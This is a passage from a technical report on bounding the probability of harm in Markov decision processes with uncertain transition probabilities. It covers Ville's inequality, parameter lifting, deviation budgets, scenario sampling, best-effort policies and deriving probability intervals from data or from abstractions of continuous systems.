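To see why, suppose the operator stops watching as soon as the bound reaches c. The average bound at the end of this procedure is at most the initial bound. It is also at least c times the probability of reaching c, since the bound is never negative. Dividing by c gives the inequality.

For c = 1, the inequality reduces to the original upper bound of 5.9% on the probability of harm. For c = 0.188, it gives an upper bound of 31% on the probability that the machine reaches F or H, while the true worst case is 14%. The inequality is loose here because some runs jump straight from N to H, where the bound is 1 rather than 0.188.

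The inequality is more useful when the initial bound is small. If it is 0.1% and the operator stops any run whose bound reaches 5%, at most 2% of runs should be stopped on average. If the operator has to stop far more than that, the uncertainty set is probably wrong. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains that a supermartingale of this kind gives a valid test of every distribution in the set simultaneously. A single run of the slow machine provides little evidence, though. Even if it ends in harm, the bound rises only from 1/17 to 1, so the result is significant at the 5.9% level at best.

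Ville's inequality also holds if the operator changes policy during the run, as long as the new policy's harm bound in the current state is lower than the old policy's. It can fail if the bounds are time-inconsistent. For example, the bound for continuing past the barriers with a shared q starts at 25% and rises to 90% if the first barrier fails. The inequality would limit the probability of this rise to 28%, but the probability is 90% if q is 0.9.

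### Re-estimating the uncertainty set during a run

So far the uncertainty set has stayed the same throughout the run. An operator who keeps collecting data will want to update it, and the bound can then rise even if nothing happens to the machine. Suppose new repair records raise the upper limit on harm during repair from 0.15 to 0.20. The bound for "always slow" then rises from 5.9% to 6.4% while the machine is still in N. The argument that the bound can't rise on average no longer applies, because the old set didn't include the new distribution.

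If the transition probabilities are fixed, the operator can avoid such jumps by intersecting each new set with all the earlier ones. The set then only shrinks, so new data can lower the bound in a state but not raise it. This works only if every one of the sets contains the true probabilities. Let α be the probability that at least one of them does not. Then

P(the bound ever reaches c or more) ≤ initial bound / c + α

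An ordinary 95% confidence set is guaranteed only for a single sample size chosen in advance, so it doesn't give α = 5% when the operator keeps updating it. With twenty independent sets, the probability that at least one excludes the true probabilities is 64%. Sets computed from the same growing log are not independent, so this probability grows more slowly, but for the usual intervals it approaches 100% if the operator never stops updating. Intersecting the sets makes the problem worse, because a single miss then excludes the true probabilities permanently.

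The operator chooses when to act on the set by looking at the data, for example by switching to the fast setting as soon as its bound looks low enough. A bound that is too low by chance makes the switch more likely. A lemma in *Universal Inference with Composite Likelihoods* (2020) shows that the probability of an error is at most α at every data-dependent stopping time if and only if the probability that an error ever occurs is at most α. Requiring the set to be right when the operator acts, whatever stopping rule the operator uses, is therefore equivalent to requiring it to be right at all times.

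Sets that meet this requirement are called confidence sequences, and Ville's inequality can also be used to build them. For each candidate value of an unknown probability, the statistician defines a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and is a supermartingale if that candidate is correct. The set consists of all candidates whose process has so far stayed below 1/α. The probability that the true value's process ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the set contains the true value at all times with probability at least 1 − α. *Positive Semidefinite Matrix Supermartingales* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as a time-uniform version of Markov's inequality, which can be used in the same way to build confidence intervals at a fixed sample size.

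Intersecting the sets in a confidence sequence doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the guarantee already requires every set to contain the true probabilities. If the intersection is empty, either one of the sets missed the true probabilities or the probabilities have changed. Dynamic uncertainty allows such changes, so old data may be of little use for predicting the next step. In that case the operator shouldn't narrow the limits just because the log is longer.

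## Methods that make the bound less pessimistic

Treating the two days at the barriers as independent gives a bound of 81% on the probability of harm, although no single value of q gives a probability above 25%. Several methods narrow this gap. Some use knowledge of how the unknown probabilities are related, and their results are still upper bounds if that knowledge is correct. Others exclude the least likely models, so their results no longer cover the worst case.

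### Cutting the parameter range into pieces

Suppose q stays the same throughout the run and lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and we split this range at 0.5. In the lower half, the first barrier fails with probability at most 0.5 and the second with probability at most 0.9, so treating the days as independent gives a bound of 45%. The upper half gives 0.9 · 0.5, which is also 45%. Since q is in one of the halves, 45% is a valid bound for the whole range. Splitting the range into more pieces brings the bound closer to the true maximum.

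| Equal pieces | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 16 | 27.5% |
| true worst case | 25% |

For an even number n of equal pieces, the bound is 0.25 + 0.4/n, so doubling the number of pieces halves the excess over 0.25. The pieces don't need to have equal widths. To prove a bound of 30%, we can start with four equal pieces. The two outer ones already have bounds of 27%, so we only need to halve the two inner ones. This gives six pieces, where equal widths would require eight.

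*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method as parameter lifting. Its opening example is a biased coin that must land heads and then tails, which has the same formula as the barriers. If the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, using the whole interval without splitting it gives an upper bound of 0.6 · 0.7, or 42%.

For a general model, the method gives every state its own copy of each parameter and lets nature set each copy to its lowest or highest value. Values in between can be ignored because the probability of harm reaches its maximum at one end of the range. With everything fixed except the parameter at one state s, the probability of harm from s is f / (1 − g), where f is the probability of reaching harm without returning to s, and g is the probability of returning to s first. If the transition probabilities at s are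 linear in the parameter, so are f and g, and the ratio either never falls or never rises as the parameter increases. The transition probabilities may contain products of different parameters but no squares, and every possible transition must keep a positive probability throughout the piece.

The result is an ordinary MDP in which nature chooses among 2^k options at a state that depends on k parameters. If the original model also has actions, the result is a game between the policy and nature.

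Computing time depends mainly on how many pieces the parameter space is split into. Quatmann and colleagues divided the space into regions where a safety property always holds and regions where it always fails, until these covered 95% of it, which is a harder task than computing one bound. A model with two parameters and 45 million states needed 119 regions and 49 minutes. The existing method in PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, did not finish within an hour. A 379-state model of a semi-autonomous vehicle needed 162 regions and less than a second with two parameters, but 621,175 regions and about 15 minutes with four.

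Most of that growth came from the task of tracing the border between safe and unsafe parameter values, not from looseness in the bounds. When Quatmann and colleagues checked 625 equal regions of the four-parameter vehicle model without cutting them further, 35% contained both safe and unsafe values, and only 5% remained unexplained. Computing a single bound doesn't require tracing that border, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially if every parameter's range needs cutting. If each range is divided into eight, four parameters give 4,096 pieces and ten give more than a billion.

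The survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) recommends parameter lifting when the ties between states have little influence or there are at most about 15 parameters. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019), a longer article that shares its main title with the 2016 paper, describes how the program Storm saves time by building the enlarged model once and replacing only the numbers for each new piece. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) puts the method inside an abstraction-refinement loop, which starts from a coarse approximation and refines it as needed.

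The bound is valid only if q stays within one piece for the whole run. It still holds if q changes within that piece, because the calculation treats each state's copy of q as independent. If q could drift by up to 0.05 during a run, extending the first three pieces upwards by 0.05 would cover every case (the fourth already ends at 0.9), and the bound would rise from 35% to 38.5%.

### One policy for all the pieces

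Splitting the range into pieces works for a fixed policy because the worst case over the whole range is the largest of the worst cases over the pieces. It also works for bounding the most harm any policy could cause, because we can maximize over policies and pieces in either order.

Finding the safest policy means choosing one policy for all the pieces, because a real controller doesn't know which piece contains the true parameter. Solving each piece as a separate game lets each have its own best policy, so the largest of the resulting bounds may not hold for any single policy.

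In the state described earlier, action a causes harm with probability x and action b with probability 1 − x. Suppose x is either between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on how two valves are connected. Action a has a bound of 20% in the low piece, and b has the same bound in the high piece, so solving a separate game for each piece seems to give an overall bound of 20%. But that bound holds only if the operator finds out how the valves are connected before choosing. Otherwise, always taking a or always taking b could cause harm 90% of the time, and even a coin toss between them only lowers the bound to 50%.

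A workable approach is to collect candidate policies, such as the best policy for each piece, and bound the probability of harm for each candidate over all the pieces. The lowest bound is valid for the policy that achieves it, though a policy outside the list might be safer.

### Limits on how often the model is wrong

When an uncertainty set allows independent choices, every transition probability can take its worst value in the same run. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, considered this too pessimistic because it rarely happens in practice. In their model, every state has best-guess probabilities and a set of possible deviations from them, but at most D deviations can occur.

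In what they call the adaptive version, nature decides during the run when to spend its budget. For a fixed policy, let x(s, d) be the worst-case probability of harm from s when d deviations remain. Their calculation, adapted from reward to harm, becomes

x(s, d) = max( Σ p⁰(s′) · x(s′, d), max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · x(s′, d − 1) )

where p⁰ is the best guess and a is the policy's action in s. The first option follows the best guess and keeps the budget, and the second deviates and uses up one unit. When d is zero, only the first remains. This is the robust update on D + 1 copies of the model, so the cost grows only in proportion to the budget.

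In the machine example, suppose the policy is "always fast" and nature can deviate once. After the deviation, the best-guess probabilities of harm apply, which are 3.9% from N and 12.2% from F. The probability of harm is highest if nature deviates on the first step, which gives 0.05 + 0.30 · 0.122, or 8.6%. Larger budgets give the following bounds.

| Deviations allowed | Always fast | Always slow |
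|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 11.2% | 5.8% |
| no limit | 11.8% | 5.9% |

Allowing one deviation is enough to make *slow* the safer policy. As the budget grows, the bounds quickly approach the values they would have with unlimited deviations, because most runs of this machine last only a few steps. A budget tightens the bounds much more when runs are long.

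The operator doesn't need to notice deviations for these fixed-policy bounds to hold, but does need to notice them to follow a policy that responds to them. Mannor and colleagues assume that the decision maker sees each deviation after it happens. They consider this reasonable if a visible event causes the deviation, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, or if the deviation produces outcomes that would hardly ever occur otherwise. In the machine example with one deviation allowed, running slow until it happens and fast afterwards lowers the bound only from 5.24% to 5.22%.

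The bound holds only if the system really deviates at most D times. Mannor and colleagues show how to choose D when deviations happen independently at each step with known probabilities. If the expected number of deviations is m, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is at most

m + (L/3) · (1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = ln(1/δ)

For example, a run might have 100 steps, each of which causes harm with probability 0.001 normally and up to 0.01 if it deviates. If each step deviates with probability 1%, the expected number of deviations m is 1. Setting δ = 0.01 then gives a limit of 5.9 deviations, so a budget of 5 suffices with 99% probability. With five deviations, the probability of harm is at most 13.5%. Adding 1% for the chance of more deviations gives a bound of 14.5%, compared with 63.4% if every step may deviate.

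An operator who trusts the figure of 1% could get a still tighter bound by building it into the model. Each step would then cause harm with probability at most 0.99 · 0.001 + 0.01 · 0.01, and the total probability of harm would be at most 10.3%. The budget is therefore most useful when somebody can justify a limit on the number of deviations but not a probability for each one. A budget is dangerous if the deviations have a common cause. If one bad batch of parts raises the risk at all 100 steps, the true probability of harm could be 63.4%, while the calculation with five deviations gives 13.5%.

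In the non-adaptive version, nature chooses in advance which states deviate on every visit. This fits a machine with a permanent fault that isn't in the model. The two versions count different things, so the adaptive bound doesn't necessarily hold in the non-adaptive case. For "always fast", if N is the one state that deviates, its worst distribution applies on every visit, and the probability of harm is 9.6% instead of the 8.6% in the table.

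Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy in the non-adaptive version is NP-hard, even when each state's uncertainty set is a line segment. For a fixed policy and a small budget D, we can still try every group of D states and solve an ordinary robust problem for each. With 1,000 states and a budget of two, there are 499,500 groups.

### Remembering what nature has already chosen

The adaptive budget works because nature's past choices limit its future ones only through a single number, the remaining budget. The same idea applies to other sets with ties between states. Grand-Clément describes k-rectangular sets for finite-horizon problems in which a run visits each state at most once. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, nature's earlier choices can restrict its options there in at most k different ways. Labeling each state with the current restriction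 produces a model with independent choices and at most k times as many states.

Suppose q at the two barriers can only be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Before the first barrier all three values are possible, and after it q is fixed at one of them. This gives four labels, one for the full set and one for each single value, and the robust update on the labelled states gives the exact worst case of 25%. If q can take any value between 0.1 and 0.9, there are infinitely many labels and the method doesn't apply, which is one reason to divide the range into pieces instead.

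Independent sets have k = 1, and a budget of D deviations has k = D + 1. Other sets need far more labels. A list of n possible environments can need almost 2^n, because nature's choices so far may be compatible with any subset of the list. A policy that uses the labels also requires the controller to see the transition probabilities that nature chose, not just the resulting states. Grand-Clément regards this as an important limitation, but, as with budgets, it doesn't affect the bound for a policy that ignores the labels.

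Splitting, budgets and labels all turn the problem back into one or more problems with independent choices. This step is hard to avoid because, according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, non-rectangular sets have no contractive robust update. Contraction makes value iteration converge for discounted reward.

### Shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Process* uses a factor model to address the conservatism of independent uncertainty sets. In this model, many states share a few unknown factors. For example, a drone might meet a gust on 30% of steps in one area and 10% in another, with each gust having the same unknown effect.

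This model is easy to solve for harm, but it gives the same bound as dropping the ties between states. Grand-Clément proves the same equivalence for discounted rewards that don't depend on the next state.

The equivalence also covers some more flexible sets. In one, the factor weights are also uncertain, independently for each state and action. In another, which *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls (s+r)-rectangular, some states have independent sets and the rest share factors. Grand-Clément suggests that using the corresponding rectangular sets directly may be easier.

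Factors could still lower the bound indirectly, through pooled data rather than through the shape of the set. If gusts have the same effect in every area, estimating that effect from all areas' observations together should give narrower limits than estimating it separately in each area.

### Finite lists of environments

In a multi-environment MDP, one environment from a short list applies for the whole run, so the upper harm probability of a fixed policy is the largest of its harm probabilities in the listed environments. If the policy uses memory, we first add its memory to the state.

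Finding the safest policy is harder because the controller can learn which environment it is in. Suppose an operator has to open one of two valves. The wrong one causes harm, the right one ends the run safely, and which valve is wrong depends on the environment. The operator can first run a test, which causes harm 2% of the time. If it causes no harm, a lamp lights up in the first environment and stays dark in the second, and the system then returns to its earlier state.

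An operator who tests once, remembers what the lamp showed and opens the correct valve has a 2% probability of harm in both environments. A stationary policy can't use the test result, because it must use the same action probabilities whenever the system is in that state. It opens one of the valves at least as often as the other, so in the environment where that valve is wrong, the probability of harm is at least 50%.

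If the environment were chosen independently at each state, the bound would not reflect the value of the test. The lamp could light as in the first environment while the wrong valve was the one from the second. The policy that tests and remembers would then have an upper harm probability of 100%.

In this example one bit of memory is enough, but in general the whole history may contain evidence about the environment. Grand-Clément notes that even finding the best average result over the listed models, instead of the best worst-case result, is intractable in general with just two models.

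The bound is exact if the true environment is on the list. If the true probabilities are only close to those of a listed environment, the bound may be too low. A modeller can guard against this by putting intervals around each environment's probabilities and evaluating the policy on each resulting interval MDP, as with the pieces of a parameter range.

### Bounds that hold for most models

The methods so far give bounds that hold for every model the modeller considers possible. If the modeller also has good information about how likely the models are, such as weather records for a drone's route, they can instead seek a bound that holds for 99% of them. This bound is a statement of confidence or credibility rather than a worst-case guarantee. In the remaining 1% of models, the probability of harm could be anything up to 100%.

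The scenario approach draws models at random and uses the sample in place of the whole set. For a policy chosen beforehand, we draw N models independently, calculate the probability of harm for each, and record the largest. The chance that more than a share ε of all models have a higher probability of harm than this is at most (1 − ε)^N, because all N draws would have had to miss those models. With ε = 1%, 459 draws reduce this chance below 1%.

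The resulting claim contains three probabilities, as in "the probability of harm is at most 2%, for at least 99% of the models, with 99% confidence". The 2% is about what happens in a run, the first 99% is about which model is true, and the second 99% is about whether the sample was representative. Combining them requires trusting the distribution over models. If the sample was representative, the overall probability of harm is then at most 3%, which is the 2% plus the 1% of models that the bound may not cover.

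The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which is a great advantage over splitting. Each draw is also an ordinary MDP calculation in which the ties between states hold automatically. But the largest value in a sample can't exceed the true worst case. For the two barriers, it approaches 25% from below, while splitting approaches it from above.

Choosing and testing a policy on the same sample weakens the guarantee, because the policy may look safe only on the models that happened to be drawn. One remedy is to test the chosen policy on a fresh sample. Another is to draw enough models for the same guarantee to hold for every candidate policy at once. With 1,000 candidates, this requires 1,146 draws, compared with 459 for a single policy fixed in advance.

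A Bayesian uncertainty set is built from a prior distribution over the unknown transition probabilities, updated with the data. The simplest is a credible set, which contains the true probabilities with, say, 99% probability under the updated distribution. Robust value iteration then gives a bound that holds with at least 99% credibility. Unlike a confidence level, credibility depends on the prior, so a different prior can give a different bound from the same data.

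This simple version can be much too cautious when there are many unknowns. In the earlier run of 100 steps, each step might instead have its own unknown harm probability, independent of the others and equally likely to be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.01. To contain all 100 values with 99% credibility, a set with separate limits for each step has to cover almost the full range, so the bound is again about 63%. But it is extremely unlikely that all 100 values are near their upper limits, and the total probability of harm is at most 46% with 99% credibility.

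A better set for this purpose would restrict the sum of the 100 values to at most 0.61, which leads directly to the 46%. The set only has to produce a bound that is unlikely to be too low, not narrow limits on each unknown probability. The disadvantage is that a different policy or kind of harm may depend on other combinations of the unknowns and need a different set.

The independence assumption matters as much here as it did for budgets. If all 100 steps share one unknown probability, equally likely to be anywhere in the same range, the 99% bound rises from 46% to 63%. Drawing models at random has the same weakness. If each draw picks the steps' values independently, the largest result among 459 draws would typically be about 47%, and no one could tell from the sample that the steps really share one value.

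### Choosing among equally robust policies

Another kind of pessimism affects the choice of policy instead of the bound. Two policies can have the same worst case even though one does better whenever the transition probabilities are less adverse. A method that compares only the bounds ranks the two policies equally, so it may select the worse one.

Suppose the machine has a second repair method with exactly known probabilities of 0.15 for H, 0.65 for N and 0.20 for G. These are the worst-case probabilities of the original method, so with "always slow" both methods give an upper bound of 5.9% on the probability of harm. But the original method is no worse than the new one under any allowed probabilities, and is usually better. With the best-guess probabilities, the probability of harm is 4.4% for the original method and 4.8% for the new one.

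*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every allowed transition function and strictly better under at least one. The paper proves that some best-effort policy also has the best possible worst case, provided the transition probabilities at different states can vary independently. Choosing that policy keeps the worst case, and therefore the guarantee, the same.

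The algorithm for finding a best-effort policy first runs robust value iteration and keeps every action that achieves the best worst-case value. It then runs value iteration again with only these actions, this time assuming the most favorable transition probabilities. If this leaves a single best policy, that policy is best-effort. If policies are still tied, the algorithm compares how quickly each policy's value improves as the transition probabilities move away from the worst case, and then how slowly it declines as they move away from the best case.

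The experiments used grid worlds in which an agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but sometimes slips and stays where it is. The agent can make each move in two ways. One has a fixed probability of slipping, and the other has a range of probabilities whose upper end equals that fixed value. The two are equally good in the worst case, but only the one with the range is best-effort.

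PRISM mostly returned whichever action came first in the model's description. On a grid with 10,000 states, its policy used the best-effort action in 85% of states when that action came first and in 21% when it came second. After the second run of value iteration, the policy used the best-effort action in every state in every test. The extra run increased the running time from about 49 to 54 seconds on this grid and roughly doubled it on grids with 100 and 900 states. In a separate implementation for sets that are rectangular by state only, comparing rates of improvement also produced the best-effort action in every state and added less than 10% to the running time.

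Abate and colleagues built these grid worlds to contain ties, so the experiments show that the method breaks ties correctly and with little computation, but not how often ties occur in real models. For harm, an important case is a state where some allowed probabilities make an accident certain whatever the controller does. Every action there has a bound of 100%, so a method that considers only the worst case might pick a reckless one. A best-effort policy would still choose an action that is safer under some allowed probabilities and never more dangerous. Abate and colleagues prove their results for discounted reward, so applying them to the probability of harm would need a separate argument.

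The method also compares only policies whose bounds tie exactly, so it rejects a policy with a bound of 5.91% in favour of one with 5.90%, even if the first is far safer under all but the least favourable probabilities. Abate and colleagues plan to study policies whose worst case is only close to the best. An operator could already include such policies by setting an acceptable limit on the harm bound and choosing, among the policies that meet it, the one with the lowest best-guess probability of harm. Of the machine's two settings, this rule would select "always fast" with a limit of 12% and "always slow" with a limit of 10%.

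## Where the probability intervals come from

So far this report has taken the limits on each transition probability, such as 0.01 and 0.05 for harm while running fast, as given. In practice, modellers usually get them by counting transitions in data or by deriving them from a more detailed model that is too large to analyse directly.

### From counts to intervals

Suppose a log contains N cases of taking action a in state s, and k of them led to state s′. The natural estimate of the transition probability is k/N. Hoeffding's inequality says how far off this estimate may be. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the true probability is within

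w = √( ln(2/δ′) / (2N) )

of k/N, provided that the N cases are independent and have the same probabilities. If only one of the two limits is needed, 1/δ′ replaces 2/δ′, as *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) derives.

A harm bound relies on the intervals for all the transitions being correct at once. The standard method divides the total allowed error δ equally among the transitions. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes this method and then improves on it. With 20 transitions and δ = 0.05, each transition gets δ′ = 0.0025. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is then at most 20 · 0.0025 = 0.05, even if the errors are related. With 1,000 observations of each state and action, w is 0.058. The number of transitions has little effect on w because it appears inside a logarithm. With 20,000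 transitions instead of 20, w would be 0.082.

The machine example has nine transitions. Suppose the log contains equally many observations of each action, and the frequencies match the best guesses exactly. Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 then gives these upper harm probabilities:

| Observations of each action | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20.3% | 17.9% |
| 1,000 | 11.2% | 10.4% |
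| 10,000 | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| best guess | 3.9% | 4.4% |

When data are scarce, running the machine slowly gives the lower of the two bounds, because a machine that runs fast needs more repairs and is therefore more affected by errors in the estimated repair probabilities. By 10,000 observations, running it fast gives the lower bound.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same width whatever the frequency, although rare events vary much less between samples than common ones. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval accounts for this. Its upper limit is the event probability for which the chance of k or fewer cases in N is δ′/2, and its lower limit is the one for which the chance of k or more is δ′/2. For 3 harms in 200 fast steps, the exact limits are about 0.001 and 0.057, whereas Hoeffding's upper limit is 0.136. With exact intervals throughout, 200 observations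 of each action give bounds of 11.7% for "always fast" and 10.9% for "always slow", about as tight as Hoeffding's bounds with 1,000 observations of each.

Most verification methods have used Hoeffding's inequality. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that one newer alternative, developed for continuous systems, is a weaker version of the Clopper-Pearson interval. Their improvements reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100. Some of the savings come from the structure of the model. For example, an action with only one possible successor needs no interval, so it uses none of the allowed error.

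An L1 ball limits the error in a whole distribution instead. For an action with k possible successors, Weissman's inequality gives a total deviation of at most

d = √( 2 · ln((2^k − 2)/δ′) / N )

where δ′ is now the share of one state and action. If the 20 transitions belong to five actions with four successors each, then δ′ = 0.01 and d = 0.120, so nature can move 0.060 of probability. The Hoeffding intervals would let it raise two successors by 0.058 each, almost twice as much in total. The ball is therefore better when several successors are about equally harmful. With a single harmful successor it has no such advantage, and it gets worse as the number of successors grows. For an action with 100 successors and the same δ′, nature could raise the probability of harm by 0.19, compared with 0.07 for Hoeffding intervals.

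### What the guarantee covers

Before data collection, the probability that the uncertainty set will contain the true dynamics is at least 1 − δ. If the set does contain them, the harm bound holds for every policy and starting state. The operator can therefore use the same data to build the set, choose the safest policy and state its bound. The scenario approach would need extra draws to do this.

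The 95% refers to how often the method produces a set that contains the true dynamics, not to the probability that a particular set does once the data are in. If a set doesn't contain them, the true probability of harm may exceed the bound by any amount. Suppose an operator starts a run only if the bound is at most 1%, with δ = 0.05. Before the data are collected, the probability that the run will happen and end in harm is at most 6%, with δ contributing 5 percentage points. Reducing δ to 0.001 lowers this limit to 1.1% and, in the example with 20 transitions, takes only about 59% more data for intervals of the same width.

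### Rare harm over many steps

Harm is often so rare that the log contains no cases of it. With 1,000 observations, 20 transitions and δ = 0.05, the exact binomial upper limit for an outcome that never occurred is the solution of (1 − u)^1000 = 0.00125, which is u = 0.0067. If harm has this probability at each of 100 steps, the probability of harm during the run is 49%. With Hoeffding's limit of 0.058, it would be 99.7%.

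Lowering the bound for 100 steps to 1% requires a limit of about 0.0001 for each step, which takes about 66,500 observations without harm for every state and action that the run may use. One harm among the observations raises the number to about 89,400. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 331 million observations. The number of harm-free observations needed is roughly proportional to the horizon and inversely proportional to the bound, so a 0.1% bound over 1,000 steps would take about 6.7 million.

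For a fixed policy, there is a cheaper way. If 299 independent runs of 100 steps each end without harm, the probability of harm per run is below 1% with 95% confidence. That is 29,900 steps in total, and the calculation doesn't depend on how anybody defined the states. But it only covers the policy that produced the runs. An interval MDP can give a bound for a policy that nobody has tried, as long as the data cover the states and actions that the policy uses. (Logs gathered by an agent that chooses its own actions need extra care.)

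Data alone can't show that a transition is impossible. If harm might occur on any step and the system runs forever, any upper limit above zero on the probability of harm per step, such as 0.0067, gives an upper bound of 1 on the probability of eventual harm. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways around this. In the "grey box" setting, the modeller knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. In the "black box" setting, the modeller doesn't know which are possible, but may assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.01, about 600 observations without a given transition are enough to rule it out with an error probability of 0.0025. The minimum has to come from knowledge of the system, since no finite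 log can establish it.

### Collecting data until the bound is good enough

Many methods repeatedly run the system, compute intervals and solve the interval MDP until the lower and upper bounds are close enough. Ordinary intervals lose their guarantee under this repeated checking, as do sets that an operator keeps updating during a run. Kueffner and colleagues found that most of the published methods make the mistake of using ordinary intervals, so their proofs of correctness fail.

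One earlier method avoided it by giving each round an exponentially smaller share of the allowed error δ. If the share halves each round, the tenth round gets less than a thousandth of δ, and in the example with 20 transitions its Hoeffding intervals are 43% wider than if it could use all of δ.

Confidence sequences are less wasteful because successive estimates use mostly the same data, so their errors are closely related. Kueffner and colleagues built several into a tool that needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. Part of this gain comes from updating the bounds locally during sampling, which lets the tool sample where it helps most. The bound depends only on the average value of an action's successors, so another improvement is to test that average directly, without first estimating each probability.

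### Cutting a continuous system into regions

The second source of intervals is abstraction, in which a finite model stands in for a larger or continuous one. Consider a vehicle whose state is its distance in metres from the centre of its lane. At each step the controller aims to halve this distance, and a gust shifts the vehicle sideways by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. It is unsafe to be more than 2 m from the centre. There are infinitely many possible distances, so robust value iteration can't list them all. A standard construction is:

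1. Cut the safe distances into regions and make each region a state. Everything beyond 2 m becomes the state H.
2. Choose a finite number of control inputs as the actions. Here there is only one, "aim for half the distance".
3. For every pair of regions, find the lowest and highest probability of moving from the first to the second in one step, over all starting points in the first. These are the limits of the interval.
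4. Solve the resulting interval MDP.

For example, from 2 m the vehicle aims for 1 m, so it leaves the lane if the gust pushes it outwards by more than 1 m, or two standard deviations. The probability of that is 2.3%. From 1.5 m the push must exceed 2.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.6%. The probability interval for the transition from the region between 1.5 m and 2 m to H is therefore 0.006 to 0.023.

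From any point in a region, the vehicle's true probabilities of moving to the other regions lie within the intervals. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature can therefore reproduce anything the real vehicle does, so the worst case over nature's choices is at least as bad as the real vehicle's. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general. If the real controller always applies the input that the finite policy assigns to the current region, the real system's probability of success lies between the lowest and highest values in the interval MDP. The same holds for the probability of harm.

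The proof requires that no region contains both safe and unsafe points. Straight-edged regions can't exactly follow a curved boundary between the two, so the modeller can count every region that touches the unsafe area as unsafe. This raises the bound but keeps it valid. The noise must also be independent from step to step, so gusts that last several steps would need an additional state variable.

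This bound has no δ because the intervals are calculated from the equations for the vehicle and the gusts. If those equations are right, the bound holds with certainty.

### Finer regions and larger models

Large regions have wide intervals because the points in them behave differently from one another. The table shows how the number of equally wide regions affects the bound on the probability that a vehicle starting at the centre leaves the lane within ten steps.

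| Regions | Intervals | Upper harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 20 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 72 | 0.8% |
| true probability | – | about 0.4% |

With a single region, nature can keep the vehicle at 2 m the whole time, but with eight regions it can only move the vehicle to the outer edge of the 25 cm strip the vehicle has reached. Once the regions are narrow, halving their width removes only about half of the remaining excess over the true value.

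How much a finer partition enlarges the model depends on the number of variables. Halving the width of the regions doubles their number in one dimension. In three dimensions, it multiplies the number of regions by eight and can multiply the number of intervals by 64. Bahmani and colleagues varied the partition of a drone model, and the results ranged from 787 states with 0.52 million transitions to 2,430 states with 14.9 million transitions. The largest version had about three times as many states as the smallest and almost 29 times as many transitions. The growth in transitions is close to the cube of the growth in states, which would make sense if a finer partition also has more actions.

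Riccardi and colleagues used a laptop to test their method on three simulated systems, each of which had to reach a goal from a given starting point without entering an unsafe area. They report lower bounds on the probability of success, and one minus such a bound is an upper bound on the probability of failure. Failure includes both entering an unsafe area before reaching the goal and never reaching the goal, so the same number is also an upper bound on the probability of harm before the goal.

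| System | Regions | Actions | Upper bound on failure | Time to build the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (position and speed of a pushed object) | 441 | 21 | 0.1% | 7 seconds |
| Mountain car (an underpowered car that must climb a hill) | 50,400 | 5 | 0.9% | 12 minutes |
| Dubins car (position and heading of a steered car) | 4,400 | 35 | 0.3% | 19 seconds |

These bounds are impressive for such short calculations, but each system has only two or three variables, and its equations and noise distribution are known exactly.

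The main purpose of the work was to let each action stand for a small range of control inputs instead of a single one. Another controller can then choose any input in the range, for example to save energy, and the bound still holds. To make this possible, the intervals have to cover every input in the range as well as every point in the region. For the mountain car, ranges of ±0.1 raised the bound on failure only from 0.9% to 1.3%, and they reduced the average cost in 100 simulated runs by 53%. With ranges of ±0.2 the bound was 26%. For the Dubins car, the bound jumped from 0.8% to 88% between the two largest ranges tested, and building the model took 42 minutes instead of half a minute. Small increases in interval width can therefore do little harm up to some point and then ruin the bound. (One figure looks wrong. For the double integrator, the reported lower bound on success rises slightly,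 from 0.892 to 0.898, when the ranges grow from ±0.3 to ±0.5, although wider ranges can only lower it.)

### When the noise or the dynamics are unknown

If part of the detailed model is unknown, the intervals must cover both the differences within a region and the sampling error. Bahmani and colleagues compare two approaches. Badings and colleagues (2023) assume that the dynamics are known and linear but the noise distribution is unknown. Nazeri and colleagues (2025) assume that the dynamics are unknown too, except for a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a small change in the starting point can change the next position.

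A modeller who knows the dynamics can learn much more from the same data. In the lane example, a modeller who knows that the controller halves the distance can calculate each gust from two successive positions. A gust recorded at 0.3 m is then as informative about what would happen at 1.8 m as one recorded there. With 1,000 recorded gusts, the modeller can count how many would push the vehicle from any given region into any other, and turn these counts into intervals as before.

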